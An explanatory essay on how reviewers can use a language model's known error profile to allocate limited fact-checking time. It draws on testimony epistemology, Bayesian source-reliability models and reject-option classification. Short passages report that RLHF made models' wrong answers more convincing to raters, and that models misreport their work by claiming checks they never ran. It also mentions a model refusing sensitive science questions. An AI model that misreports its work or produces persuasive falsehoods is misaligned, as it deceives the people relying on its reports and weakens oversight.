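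In the same study, answers also got worse over a conversation in the three fields that required sources, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer came back in later ones. In coding, the error rate fell, probably because the questions became narrower. Few people would think to single out sourced claims late in a long conversation for checking, but these claims are very easy to recognise.

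### Does one model's profile fit another?

Arithmetic, recent events and specialist fields only partly describe where models fail now. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 18 models act as graders. In each case, the model had to decide whether an AI-written research report, or the record of an AI's coding work, met one specific requirement. Human annotators had already settled the right answer in all 2,458 cases. The errors of three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped on average by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding.

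The three models' errors still overlapped much more than they would have by chance, since each model was right over 90% of the time on research reports. As with the puzzles of Kelly and colleagues, some items were hard for every model. But a reviewer who used GPT-5.4's list of errors to check Claude Opus 4.7 would have looked at the wrong items most of the time.

When grading coding work, GPT-5.4 was too strict and treated optional steps as compulsory, while the other two models sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was too lenient and Claude Opus 4.7 was the strict one. Someone using GPT-5.4 as a grader should therefore recheck the coding work it fails and the research reports it passes.

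Overall scores hide such differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 83.0 and 83.8 on coding, but 72.1 and 86.4 on requirements about tool use. Bolton and colleagues found a similar pattern in arithmetic. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, it was still right about whether the digit was odd or even 92.7% of the time. A smaller model from the same family was right 69.5% of the time, despite being more accurate overall, and the models from Google and Meta did no better than chance.

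The strongest model varied by field when Artificial Analysis (2025) first published its results. Claude Opus 4.1 led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### What happens after an update?

People who work with a model for long enough build up their own informal error profile, and an update can make it wrong overnight. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), before chatbots were common. They showed that a more accurate AI can make a team of person and AI perform worse if the update introduces errors where the person has learned to trust it. They measured the compatibility of an update as follows:

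compatibility = items that both versions get right ÷ items that the old version got right

Suppose an old model gets 160 of 200 statements right and the new one gets 180 right. If the new model's 20 errors are all on statements the old one also got wrong, compatibility is 100%. If the errors are all on statements the old one got right, compatibility is 140 ÷ 160, or 87.5%. The two updates are equally accurate, but a user who had learned which 160 statements to accept without checking would miss 20 errors after the second update and none after the first.

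Updates can also change how reliably an answer indicates knowledge. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it has to answer from memory, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower. Someone who had learned that Mythos 5 usually declined when it didn't know the answer would trust Mythos 5.1 too much.

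The model that answers can change even without an update. Claude Fable 5 refuses some questions in sensitive areas of science, and an optional setting passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the setting on, but 55.56% if the refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered more than a third of the questions. A reviewer who uses Fable 5's error profile on such topics may be checking answers from Opus 4.8.

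Error rates also depend on a model's settings. In *HalluHard*, 46.4% of GPT-5.2's claims about legal cases failed when it answered without reasoning first, and 25.7% failed at the highest reasoning setting. For Claude Opus 4.5, more reasoning made almost no difference. A usable profile therefore has to state the model's version, tools and settings, and someone has to retest the model when any of these change.

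### How training changes which errors remain

Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers. An error lowers the rating only if the rater notices it, so training makes noticeable errors rarer but does little about the others. It may even favour wrong answers that look convincing, even if the model has no intention to mislead.

Suppose a model makes ten errors in a typical report and reviewers would recognise five of them. Training then removes four of those five and none of the others. The report now has six errors, but reviewers would recognise only one of them. Their detection rate has fallen from 50% to 17%, although they are as skilled as before.

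In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge models' answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings. People had only a few minutes for each answer. The training made the answers more convincing but not more correct. People accepted wrong answers more often afterward, by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18.3 points on programming tasks. The models were small and are now old, and people with more time might have done better, but reviewers with a checking budget are also short of time.

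Later evidence is mixed. *HalluHard* reports unsupported claims that cite real sources, as one would expect if raters checked that references exist but seldom read them. Fan and colleagues' own explanation, that the details are rare in the training text, fits their data equally well.

On the other hand, some errors that are hard for users to see have become rarer. OpenAI used coding tasks chosen to provoke its models into misreporting their work, for example by claiming to have run a check they never ran. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra did this a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. A user who sees only the final message can't easily catch such a false report, but a developer can by comparing the message with the record of what the model did.

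OpenAI tests factual accuracy on past ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, and GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test counts any factual error in the new answer, including ones no user had flagged. But it includes a conversation only if a user noticed something wrong, so the test will underrepresent topics on which users rarely notice errors.

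## Does a source's record of errors justify doubting only part of what it says?

Even an up-to-date error profile describes only answers that a model has already given. To use it on a new report, a reviewer has to reason from those answers to statements that nobody has checked yet:

1. The model often makes errors on matters of kind K.
2. This statement is of kind K.
3. So this statement deserves more doubt than the rest of the report.

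People often reason like this about each other. A friend who is always wrong about train times, for example, may be an excellent judge of restaurants. But the argument has three gaps. It requires someone to have found out which of the earlier answers were wrong. The statement also belongs to many kinds besides K, and the model may do well on some of them. Finally, because the conclusion compares the statement with the rest of the report, it assumes that errors on K reveal little about the rest. Philosophers of testimony, who study what people learn from being told things, have worked on all of these problems, mostly for human witnesses and experts.

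### Knowing the record without being an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The layperson can consider the experts' arguments, their credentials, how many other experts agree with them and any signs of bias. Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. But a track record consists of answers to questions in the expert's field, and a layperson can't tell which were right.

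Goldman's solution is that a layperson may be unable to check a statement at one time but able to check it at another. Only a specialist can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. People who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell whether it works after the repair. If someone keeps getting such things right, and there are too many possible answers for luck to explain it, a layperson can infer that this person has expertise.

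A record of a model's errors can grow in the same way. A reviewer who couldn't have predicted last quarter's battery sales can compare the model's old forecast with the published figure. But some answers take years to become checkable, and others never do. If nobody at the company can recognise an error in battery chemistry, a profile built from errors its staff noticed will list no chemistry errors, however many the model makes. Such a profile gives good reason to doubt the kinds of statement it lists but little reason to trust the others. Test questions with answers written by chemists would avoid this problem.

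Goldman admits that track records are often unavailable. A juror, for example, can't look up how often an expert witness has been right. Someone who relies on a language model is better off in this respect, because a model, unlike a witness, can be tested on thousands of questions.

The reviewer also has an easier decision to make than Goldman's layperson. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) distinguishes two ways of responding to conflicting experts: assessing the issue oneself and assessing how reliable the experts are. Goldman chose the second because laypeople have little hope of settling the issue themselves. A reviewer with an error profile does both, using what she knows about the model's reliability to choose which statements to look up. If she doubts a correct statement because of the profile, she loses three minutes, but if she trusts a false one, the error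 goes to the board. The argument must therefore be stronger to justify leaving statements unchecked than to justify checking them.

She might hope to save those three minutes by asking another model whether it agrees. Goldman shows when agreement counts as evidence. Suppose X asserts a claim and Y agrees. Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y agrees | X asserts the claim and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X asserts the claim and it is false)

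A guru's blind followers fail this test because they agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the agreement of even a thousand of them adds no evidence. Agreement between two models that learned from much the same text may add only a little. Suppose the second model agrees with 95% of the first model's true statements and 60% of its false ones. If a statement has a 20% chance of being wrong, the second model's agreement lowers that chance only to about 14%.

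### One statement, many kinds

Suppose the battery report states that the duty on imported cells rose by 2.5 percentage points last quarter, and links to a government notice. This is a recent figure, a claim about import rules, the result of a subtraction and a sourced statement. If the model has been wrong on 20% of recent figures and 4% of sourced statements, how much should the reviewer doubt this one?

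Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises when an item belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome one wants to predict occurs at different rates in the two (Roth and Tolbert, 2025, *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, adapting a definition by the philosopher Alan Hájek).

They illustrate it with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended but only ten paid for. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian and a former scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we judge him as a member of the crowd, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian.

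The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable data. That rules out the 99% but doesn't help to choose between scouts and Canadians. Roth and Tolbert say that there are no data on Canadian scouts, because Alfred is the only one. But nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid, so at least one Canadian scout must have paid, and that can only be Alfred. Real records seldom allow such a deduction. A reviewer who follows Reichenbach's advice soon reaches classes such as "sourced recent figures about import duties", for which there may be only six test questions, too few to estimate an error rate.

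Roth and Tolbert accept that statistics alone can't solve the problem for a single case, but they argue that it shrinks when someone makes many predictions, because one can then test a disagreement between two ways of classifying things. They call a set of predictions ε-consistent with a class if the average prediction for the class is within ε of the actual rate. Two sets of predictions can both be consistent with all the usual classes and still disagree about many individual cases. But the cases on which they disagree form a new class, and the two sets can't both be consistent with that class.

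For example, a company might have one profile that sorts statements by topic and predicts errors in 20% of recent figures, and another that sorts them by whether they have a source and predicts errors in 4% of those that do. Each is right on average about its own class, but they give different rates for recent figures with a source. The company can check 50 of these from past reports. The topic profile predicts ten errors and the source profile predicts two. If the checkers find three, the topic profile is almost certainly wrong about this group and needs a separate entry for figures with a source. Over enough checks, a rate halfway between the two predictions would be evidence against both profiles.

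The reviewer only needs her checks to find more errors over a year than other checks would have. She doesn't have to know the one true probability that the statement about duties is wrong, if there is such a thing. But someone has to pool the results of many reports, since a single report may contain only a handful of recent figures with a source.

The same difficulty arises for process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman called Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree near the house. The process behind her belief can be described as using her eyesight, which is fairly reliable. It can also be described as identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, or as identifying the species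 of a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, the window pane), which people are generally bad at. The theory can't be used to judge whether Smith's belief is justified until it specifies which of these processes counts. Conee and Feldman argue that neither common sense nor science nor context picks out the right one, and they call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". According to PhilArchive's overview of the debate, there is no agreement on whether any proposed solution works.

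Conee and Feldman also set conditions for a solution, and some of these are good advice for anyone compiling an error profile. One is that the process must be chosen by a general principle, because otherwise anyone can pick a convenient process for each case. They compare picking case by case to explaining horse races by saying that the "suitable" type of horse wins, and then deciding after each race which horses were suitable. A reviewer makes this mistake if she finds that the duty figure is wrong and concludes that the model is weak on import rules, since she could equally have blamed the recent date or the subtraction. She should name the slice first and then check whether the model gets new statements in it wrong unusually often.

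Conee and Feldman also rule out descriptions that already say whether a belief is justified, such as "belief based on adequate evidence". For the same reason, "statements the model made up" is not a valid slice.

The philosopher Michael Bishop thinks the reviewer can't avoid the problem by rejecting reliabilism. He argues that it affects anyone who defends a belief by pointing out that it came from a reliable method, whatever theory of justification they hold. Conee (2013) disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem*. But a reviewer who skips a statement because the model is usually right about such things is defending her trust in the way Bishop describes, so she has to be able to say why that is the right class of statements to judge it by.

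### Why the cause of an error matters

Knowing why a model fails makes it much easier to choose the class. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, argues for relying on explanations of this kind when judging human speakers. Her main target is the view that a hearer may presume any speaker to be trustworthy, without evidence, unless there is a particular reason not to. She thinks a hearer should always assess the speaker, if only by staying alert to warning signs. What the hearer assesses is whether the speaker is trustworthy with respect to one utterance. For someone who asserts P, this means that:

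- the utterance is sincere, and
- the speaker is competent about P, so that if she were sincerely to assert P on this occasion, P would be true.

On this definition, we can trust part of what someone says without trusting all of it. Notoriously inaccurate people are still likely to be right about what they had for breakfast, and a generally reliable person may be wrong about something she is emotionally involved in.

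Fricker accepts that a track record can be evidence of a speaker's competence, but she thinks a theory that explains why the speaker says what they do will predict more accurately than a mere correlation. Where the two conflict, she thinks the theory should override the correlation.

Knowing why a model makes arithmetic errors helps a reader decide which of its claims to doubt. If the model got many long sums wrong because it lost track of columns and carries, most of these errors should disappear once it runs code. A reader who doesn't know the cause will go on doubting every sum, even when the model runs code. Knowing the cause also helps to justify trusting the rest of the report, since trouble with carrying digits shouldn't make a model worse at describing how a battery works.

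But there is no known explanation for many weaknesses, such as most models' failure on one of Kelly and colleagues' spatial puzzles. A plausible explanation can also be wrong, and Roth and Tolbert point out that people still have to test theories about mechanisms against data.

Fricker does allow a hearer to assume by default that a sincere speaker is right about everyday matters, such as the speaker's own name or a familiar object in front of her, as long as there are no signs to the contrary. Fricker says this is justified only insofar as people are nearly always right about such things. By that standard, a reviewer who leaves 170 statements unchecked needs evidence that the model is nearly always right about statements like those. Experience with people is a poor substitute for that evidence, since current models still miscount objects in pictures where most people can count them easily.

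*Against Credibility* (2012) objects that the demand to monitor speakers is untenable given the evidence on how speakers and hearers interact. The objection seems especially strong for readers of AI-written reports. Fricker expects hearers to detect insincerity from tone of voice and manner, but a model sounds equally confident whether its work is good or bad. However, Fricker never thought that manner would reveal honest mistakes. She says that to judge competence outside everyday matters, a hearer needs to know something about the speaker's particular talents and failings. An error profile gives the reviewer this kind of knowledge without her having to infer it from the text.

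The argument for doubting a model's statements of kind K doesn't depend on whether the model means what it says, although Fricker's theory is about speakers with beliefs and intentions, and a language model may have neither. She excludes what she calls the "barometer" approach, which looks for correlations between the sounds that creatures make and the state of the world without treating the creatures as agents. But a reviewer can take roughly this approach to a model by treating its report as a set of instrument readings. The reviewer then needs to know only whether P would be true if the model stated it, not whether the model is sincere. Fricker thought such correlations would be hard to find in human speech, where the listener would have only sounds to go on. A tester can read a model's sentences and sort them by subject, so correlations between subjects and errors are much easier to find.

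### False in one thing, false in everything

The old legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything") goes against topic-by-topic trust. An Oregon statute once required judges, on proper occasions, to tell jurors that if a witness was false in one part of his testimony, they should distrust the other parts too.

American judges have long disagreed about how far to apply the maxim "false in one thing, false in everything." In 1871 the Illinois Supreme Court held that its use depends on the witness's motive. Jurors should be charitable about a mistake, but if a witness lies about one material fact, they may reject the rest of the testimony unless other evidence supports it. In the Mississippi case *Finley v. Hunt* (1878), Judge Chalmers ruled that the maxim is only advice to the jury and that a judge may not present it as a binding rule. In another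 Mississippi case, *Turner v. State* (1909), a dissenting judge called the maxim dangerous and wanted juries to apply it only to witnesses who knew their statements were false.

In a 1910 Oregon opinion, Justice Slater quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore on the reason for treating lies and mistakes differently. Wigmore wrote that a person may err in memory, observation or skill on one point and still be competent on others, and he contrasted such errors with deliberate falsehood. He was explaining the idea behind the maxim but didn't support it, and the dissent in *Turner v. State* lists him among those who had discarded it.

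The distinction is easier to apply to a model if we think about the causes of errors. Poor eyesight affects what a witness says about distant faces but not what she says about a conversation, while a wish to deceive could affect anything she says. A reviewer may not know whether a model can lie, but she can ask whether the cause of one error could also have affected other statements. It probably couldn't if the model misaligned two columns of digits. It quite possibly could if the model cited a source that doesn't exist or reported a check it never ran, because neither fault is limited to a particular topic. In those cases, she should have less confidence in the whole report, apart from statements she can confirm in some other way. The Illinois court made a similar exception for testimony that other evidence supports.

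Mistakes can also have a cause that affects every topic. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) suggests, half in jest, finding economists who believed in an early settlement of the Americas when that view was unpopular, and investing in the companies they recommend. If general reasoning ability exists, people who could identify the truth among competing claims about prehistory should also be good at this in economics. By the same logic, a source that is often wrong about one subject would deserve a little less trust on every subject.

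How much less has to be measured, and the answer may differ between people and models. Kelly and colleagues' results on near-copies showed that a single failure can reveal little even about almost identical tasks, but a model that does badly on a whole subject might still be weaker in other subjects too.

### How much one error should change

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, describe mathematically how to learn from a source without knowing how reliable it is. They assume that the source is either fully reliable, in which case its reports are always true, or a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability *a* whether or not the claim is true. Each report then changes two beliefs at once, one about the claim and the other about the source. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the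 formula for the belief about the source:

P(reliable | positive report) = h × r ÷ (h × r + (1 − r) × a)

Here *h* is the probability of the claim before the report, and *r* is the probability that the source is reliable. Suppose *r* is 0.8, *a* is 0.5, and the source reports something unlikely, with an *h* of 0.1. The report lowers the probability that the source is reliable from 0.8 to 0.44 and raises the probability of the claim from 0.1 to 0.5. It seems reasonable that both should change when a trusted source reports something surprising.

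Suppose a reviewer finds that the claim is false. A fully reliable source never reports a falsehood, so the probability that this one is reliable drops to zero, and all its other reports no longer count as evidence. This is the harshest form of *falsus in omnibus*, and it applies to honest mistakes as much as to lies.

The result depends on two assumptions: that a source is either perfect or random, and that it is equally reliable in all its reports. Merdes and colleagues say that these are clearly idealisations, though plausible as a minimal model for someone who knows almost nothing about the source. They compare this model with one by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which allows every degree of reliability from always right to always wrong. In Olsson's model, one error no longer rules out trusting the source's other reports, but the source still has a single reliability for all subjects.

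To represent an error profile, we need separate error rates for the slice and for everything else, and some uncertainty about how they are connected. Take a model that is known to be bad at arithmetic. The reviewer thinks that its errors are probably confined to arithmetic but that it may be careless throughout. The numbers are invented:

| | Errors confined to arithmetic | Careless throughout |
|---|---|---|
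| Probability before any checks | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic statements that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Other statements that are wrong | 1% | 10% |

Before any checks, she should expect 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% of the other statements to be wrong.

If she finds an arithmetic error, nothing changes. Such an error is equally likely in both columns, so it is no evidence for either, and she is right to go on trusting the rest of the report as much as before. But if she checks one of the other statements and finds that it is wrong, Bayes' rule gives

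P(careless throughout | error) = (0.2 × 0.10) ÷ (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.71

The expected error rate for the other statements rises to 0.71 × 10% + 0.29 × 1%, or about 7.4%. If the report contains another 169 such statements, she should now expect between 12 and 13 of them to be wrong, up from fewer than five.

Correct statements are much weaker evidence, because they are common in both columns. After that one error, she would need 25 correct statements in a row to bring the probability of "careless throughout" back below 0.2. At three minutes each, checking them would take 75 minutes, which is more than the total time she has for checking.

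These results depend on the starting probabilities. A reviewer who gave "careless throughout" a starting probability of only 0.05 would raise it to 0.34 after finding one error outside arithmetic, and would then expect an error rate of 4.1%. The starting probability should come from checks on the same model's earlier reports, if there are any.

They also depend on arithmetic errors being equally common in both columns. Suppose a model that is careless throughout gets 40% of its arithmetic wrong. A single arithmetic error then raises the probability that the model is careless throughout from 0.2 to 0.33, and the expected error rate for other statements from 2.8% to 4%. The maxim is partly right here, because carelessness causes errors in both arithmetic and other statements. An arithmetic error justifies doubting only the arithmetic if a model that is sound on everything else is as likely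 to make it as one that is careless throughout.

When that condition holds, checking arithmetic reveals nothing about the rest of the report. A reviewer who checks only sums will still put the probability of "careless throughout" at 0.2 after a thousand checks. If the model is careless throughout, one in ten of its other statements is wrong, but she will expect fewer than three in a hundred to be wrong until she checks some of them.

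## How should a fixed amount of checking be divided?

Every check inside the profile uses time that the reviewer could have spent on a statement outside it, so she needs a way to compare the two. The value of a check depends on four quantities:

- p, the probability that the statement is wrong
- d, the detection rate for statements of that kind
- L, the cost of an error that stays in the report
- c, the cost of the check

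If she leaves the statement alone, the expected loss is p × L. If she checks it, she pays c, and the error stays in only if she fails to recognise it, so the expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper choice when

p × d × L > c

This assumes that correcting a recognised error takes little effort and that she never changes a statement that was right. With a fixed amount of time, she should rank statements by p × d × L per minute of checking and work down the list until the time runs out.

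The table applies this to the battery report. The numbers are invented, and checks now take different lengths of time.

| | Wrong (p) | Detection rate (d) | Cost of a missed error (L) | Minutes per check | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import rules | 10% | 50% | $2,000 | 10 | $10.00 |
| Recent figures | 20% | 75% | $100 | 3 | $5.00 |
| Battery chemistry | 25% | 5% | $200 | 5 | $0.50 |
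| Everything else | 1% | 75% | $50 | 3 | $0.13 |

Chemistry has the highest error rate, but this reviewer would recognise so few of the errors that checking it is nearly worthless. She should check claims about import rules first, although they are wrong only half as often as recent figures. If she spends her hour on six claims about import rules, she catches an error in only about three reports out of ten, but saves $600 per report on average. Checking twenty recent figures instead would catch three errors per report but save only $300, so the checks that catch the most errors don't always prevent the largest losses.

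If her time costs $1 a minute, every claim about import rules and every recent figure is worth checking. The ten claims and 30 figures would take 190 minutes to check, so the company should have given her about three hours.

The cost of a missed error is usually the hardest of these numbers to find. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define the "price of error" as the amount a user would pay to avoid one error, and estimate it for medical diagnosis. They assume that a malpractice suit costs $500,000, that doctors face about one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, that two thirds of suits follow a genuine error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. One wrong diagnosis in 1,500 then leads to a suit, which gives a price of $333, although they also describe their estimate as about $1,000. The calculation omits harm to the patient, so the true price is surely higher. When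 the price is uncertain, they advise trying a range of values, because the best choice often stays the same across a wide range.

### Machines that may decline to answer

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems that can "reject" an item, which in practice often means passing it to a person. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each rejection as a loss of c, Chow's rule is to reject an item whenever the probability that the system's best answer is wrong exceeds c. This is the reviewer's rule when the reviewer catches every error and all errors carry the same loss.

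*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error. The system should answer if its chance of being right is above 0.8, whether that chance is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps users of error profiles, which give only rough error rates. If a check costs $3 and a missed error costs $100, a reviewer who catches every error should check any slice in which more than 3% of statements are wrong. She doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 15% or 25%. The exact rates matter only when she doesn't have time to check every slice above the threshold.

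A reviewer who can't quantify how serious errors are can still use the rule. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that three aims lead to the same strategy: minimising total loss, answering as many items as possible while keeping errors below a set rate, and minimising errors while answering a set share of items. If she can check 200 items and all errors are equally serious, she should check the 200 most likely to be wrong.

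All of this depends on accurate probability estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of item. A reviewer could similarly set a lower threshold for checking a slice whose error rate was estimated from only a few test questions.

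The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject an item. In ambiguity rejection, the item falls in a region where the model is unreliable. In novelty rejection, the item is too unlike anything in the training data for anyone to count on the model's answer. An error profile gives reasons only for ambiguity rejection, because it can't list weaknesses in areas that no test question covered.

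Selective prediction means letting a model answer only where it is likely to be right and passing the rest to a person. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes its performance with two numbers: coverage, the fraction of items the model answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. When items are ranked from most to least trusted, a risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the model answers more of the list, from only the top item to all of them, and a better ranking gives a lower curve.

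### An example with 1,000 claims

Suppose a model has written 1,000 claims and its profile covers 200 of them. Of these 200, 30 (15%) are wrong. Of the other 800, 10 (1.25%) are wrong. The reviewers can check 200 claims and recognise every error among those they check.

Reviewers find 30 errors if they check the 200 in-profile claims, but an average of eight if they check 200 claims chosen at random from the whole set.

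The risk-coverage curve shows the same advantage and where it ends. Before any checks, 4% of the claims are wrong. After 100 in-profile checks, 25 errors remain among 900 unchecked claims, or 2.8%, and after 200 checks the rate is 1.25%. Further checks still find errors but don't lower the rate among unchecked claims, because the profile doesn't distinguish between the remaining 800 and reviewers have to choose from them at random. A guide that could rank claims within each group would lower the curve further.

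Even a finer guide, such as a model's confidence in each label, may not show when to stop checking. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) had models sort tweets about disasters, then simulated people checking the fifth of the labels that each model was least sure of. When they varied that share, they found no obvious best value, and almost every model reached 100% accuracy only when people checked every label.

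So far, every error in the example has been equally harmful. A check inside the profile is 12 times as likely to find an error as one outside (15% against 1.25%), so errors outside must be more than 12 times as harmful before checking there prevents more harm. They might be if the profile covers small rounding errors and the other claims include safety warnings. Even if all errors are equally harmful, reviewers should check outside the profile if the claims inside are so technical that they would recognise fewer than one in 12 of the errors there, but would recognise every error outside.

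Now suppose the profile is out of date. An update has given the model a search tool that fixed most of the old weaknesses, but the update has also introduced new ones. Only 2% of in-profile claims are now wrong, while 4.5% of the others are, so the total is still 40 errors.

| Where the 200 checks go | Errors found, current profile | Errors found, outdated profile |
|---|---|---|
| All inside the profile | 30 | 4 |
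| At random | 8 | 8 |
| All outside the profile | 2.5 | 9 |

If the profile is outdated, the reviewers would do better to check at random, but they usually don't know whether it is. Let q be the probability that it is outdated. Following the profile then finds 30 − 26q errors on average, and random checking finds eight whatever q is, so the profile is the better choice unless q is above about 0.85. The threshold is this high because following a current profile finds 22 more errors than random checking, while following an outdated one finds only four fewer. The threshold would be much lower if the errors outside the profile were more serious.

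The reviewers can also change their plan partway through. If they pick their first 50 in-profile claims at random and the profile is current, they should find seven or eight errors, and the chance of finding at most one is about 0.1%. If the profile is outdated, that chance is about 74%. Reviewers who find at most one error and then spend the remaining 150 checks outside the profile will find about seven errors in all, nearly as many as with random checking from the start.

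Checks aimed only at a model's known weaknesses, such as arithmetic, can show that an old weakness has gone, but they can't reveal a new one elsewhere. To notice new weaknesses, reviewers have to keep some checks for a random audit, even though *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) found such audits least informative for long documents with few errors.

### When the reviewer may be wrong

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to passing an item to a person, as if all people were equally good at all items. Learning to defer drops this assumption and trains a system to decide, for each item, whether to answer or hand it to an expert. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if only the number of errors matters, the system should hand over an item when the expert is at least as likely as the model to get it right. If handing over carries a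 fixed penalty instead, the problem becomes the one Chow studied.

By this rule, some claims in the profile should not go to the reviewer. If the model is right about 75% of chemistry claims and a business analyst working alone would be right about 60%, the model's answer should stand unless a chemist is available. The comparison isn't exact, because an expert in this setting answers from scratch, whereas a reviewer sees the model's answer first. She may catch more errors than her own accuracy would suggest if a source is easy to look up, or fewer if the model's answer persuades her.

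Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tested this kind of division on photographs used to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and an algorithm about 4%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images but was far worse than average on a small group. Raghu and colleagues ranked the images by the difference between the expected human error and the algorithm's, gave the algorithm those where it had the greatest advantage, and left the rest to doctors. This reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, lower than either achieved alone.

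Part of that gain came from giving the remaining images more attention. The total amount of human effort stayed the same, so several doctors could judge each image that the algorithm didn't handle. A reviewing team has the same option. Suppose that each reviewer recognises half of the errors in the 1,000-claim example. After one reviewer has passed an in-profile claim, the probability that it is wrong is still

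(0.15 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.15 × 0.5) = 8.1%

A second reviewer would find an error in about 4% of such claims, compared with 0.6% for a first check outside the profile. The second check would therefore find more than six times as many errors per claim, provided that the two reviewers tend to miss different errors. If neither reviewer knows any chemistry, for example, a second check adds little for chemistry errors.

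The checking budget also has to be divided by expertise, because an hour of a customs lawyer's time can't replace an hour of a chemist's, and both may be busy on the day the report is due. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits how many cases each expert can take in each period, since a workload that is reasonable over a month can still be impossible on a particular day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lets the penalty for handing over an item vary with how many are already waiting. A doubtful claim about import duties that was worth sending to the lawyer yesterday may not be worth sending today if the queue has grown long.

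### Should each kind of statement get its own share?

So far, the reviewer has ranked all statements on one list. She could instead check a set share of each kind of statement, perhaps a fifth of the figures and a fifth of the legal claims. This would make sense if her guide to errors worked well for some kinds of statement and badly for others, because a score of 0.7 could then mean something different for a figure than for a legal claim.

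*Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (Yang, 2026) compared the two approaches on programming and mathematics problems. Small language models wrote the answers, and Yang scored each answer's uncertainty from the probabilities of the words the model chose. One policy ranked all answers together by uncertainty divided by the cost of checking. The other sorted the answers into four groups by cost and ranked them the same way within each group.

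Choosing answers to check group by group sometimes worked better than choosing them from a single list, and sometimes worse. On programming problems answered by LLaMA3-8B, with 10% of the resources needed to check everything, it raised the share of chosen answers that were wrong from 71% to 88%. On mathematics problems answered by Qwen3-8B, it lowered that share from 52% to 32%, not far above the 24% expected from random checking.

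Separate shares can help when errors are concentrated in a group where the score is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. In the most expensive quarter of Qwen3-8B's programming answers, 71% were wrong, but the score was only weakly related to the errors, and a single list gave this group too few checks. But if the score works about equally well in every group, fixed shares use up checks on groups with few errors. Yang tries both policies on a small sample first and uses separate groups only if they do at least as well there and the groups clearly differ. A company with a few dozen checked reports could do the same.

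### Should reviewers prefer errors they can fix?

Finding an error is only useful if somebody can then do something about it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewers should therefore not simply start with the answers most likely to be wrong. They rank answers by

review value = estimated risk of error × ease of correction × severity ÷ cost of review

The formula is the same as the rule p × d × L ÷ c, except that ease of correction replaces the detection rate. A wrong number is easy to correct if the right one is in the table the answer cites. When an answer overstates how widely a finding applies, a reviewer may see that it goes too far without knowing what it should say instead.

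Park and colleagues tested the ranking on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were correct, and the researchers had planted five types of error in the other 360. With a budget of 20%, reviewers could check 144 answers, so at least 216 of the wrong answers (60%) had to go unreviewed. Ranking by review value left 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed and ranking by risk alone left 60.5%, so the two methods were almost equally good at picking out wrong answers.

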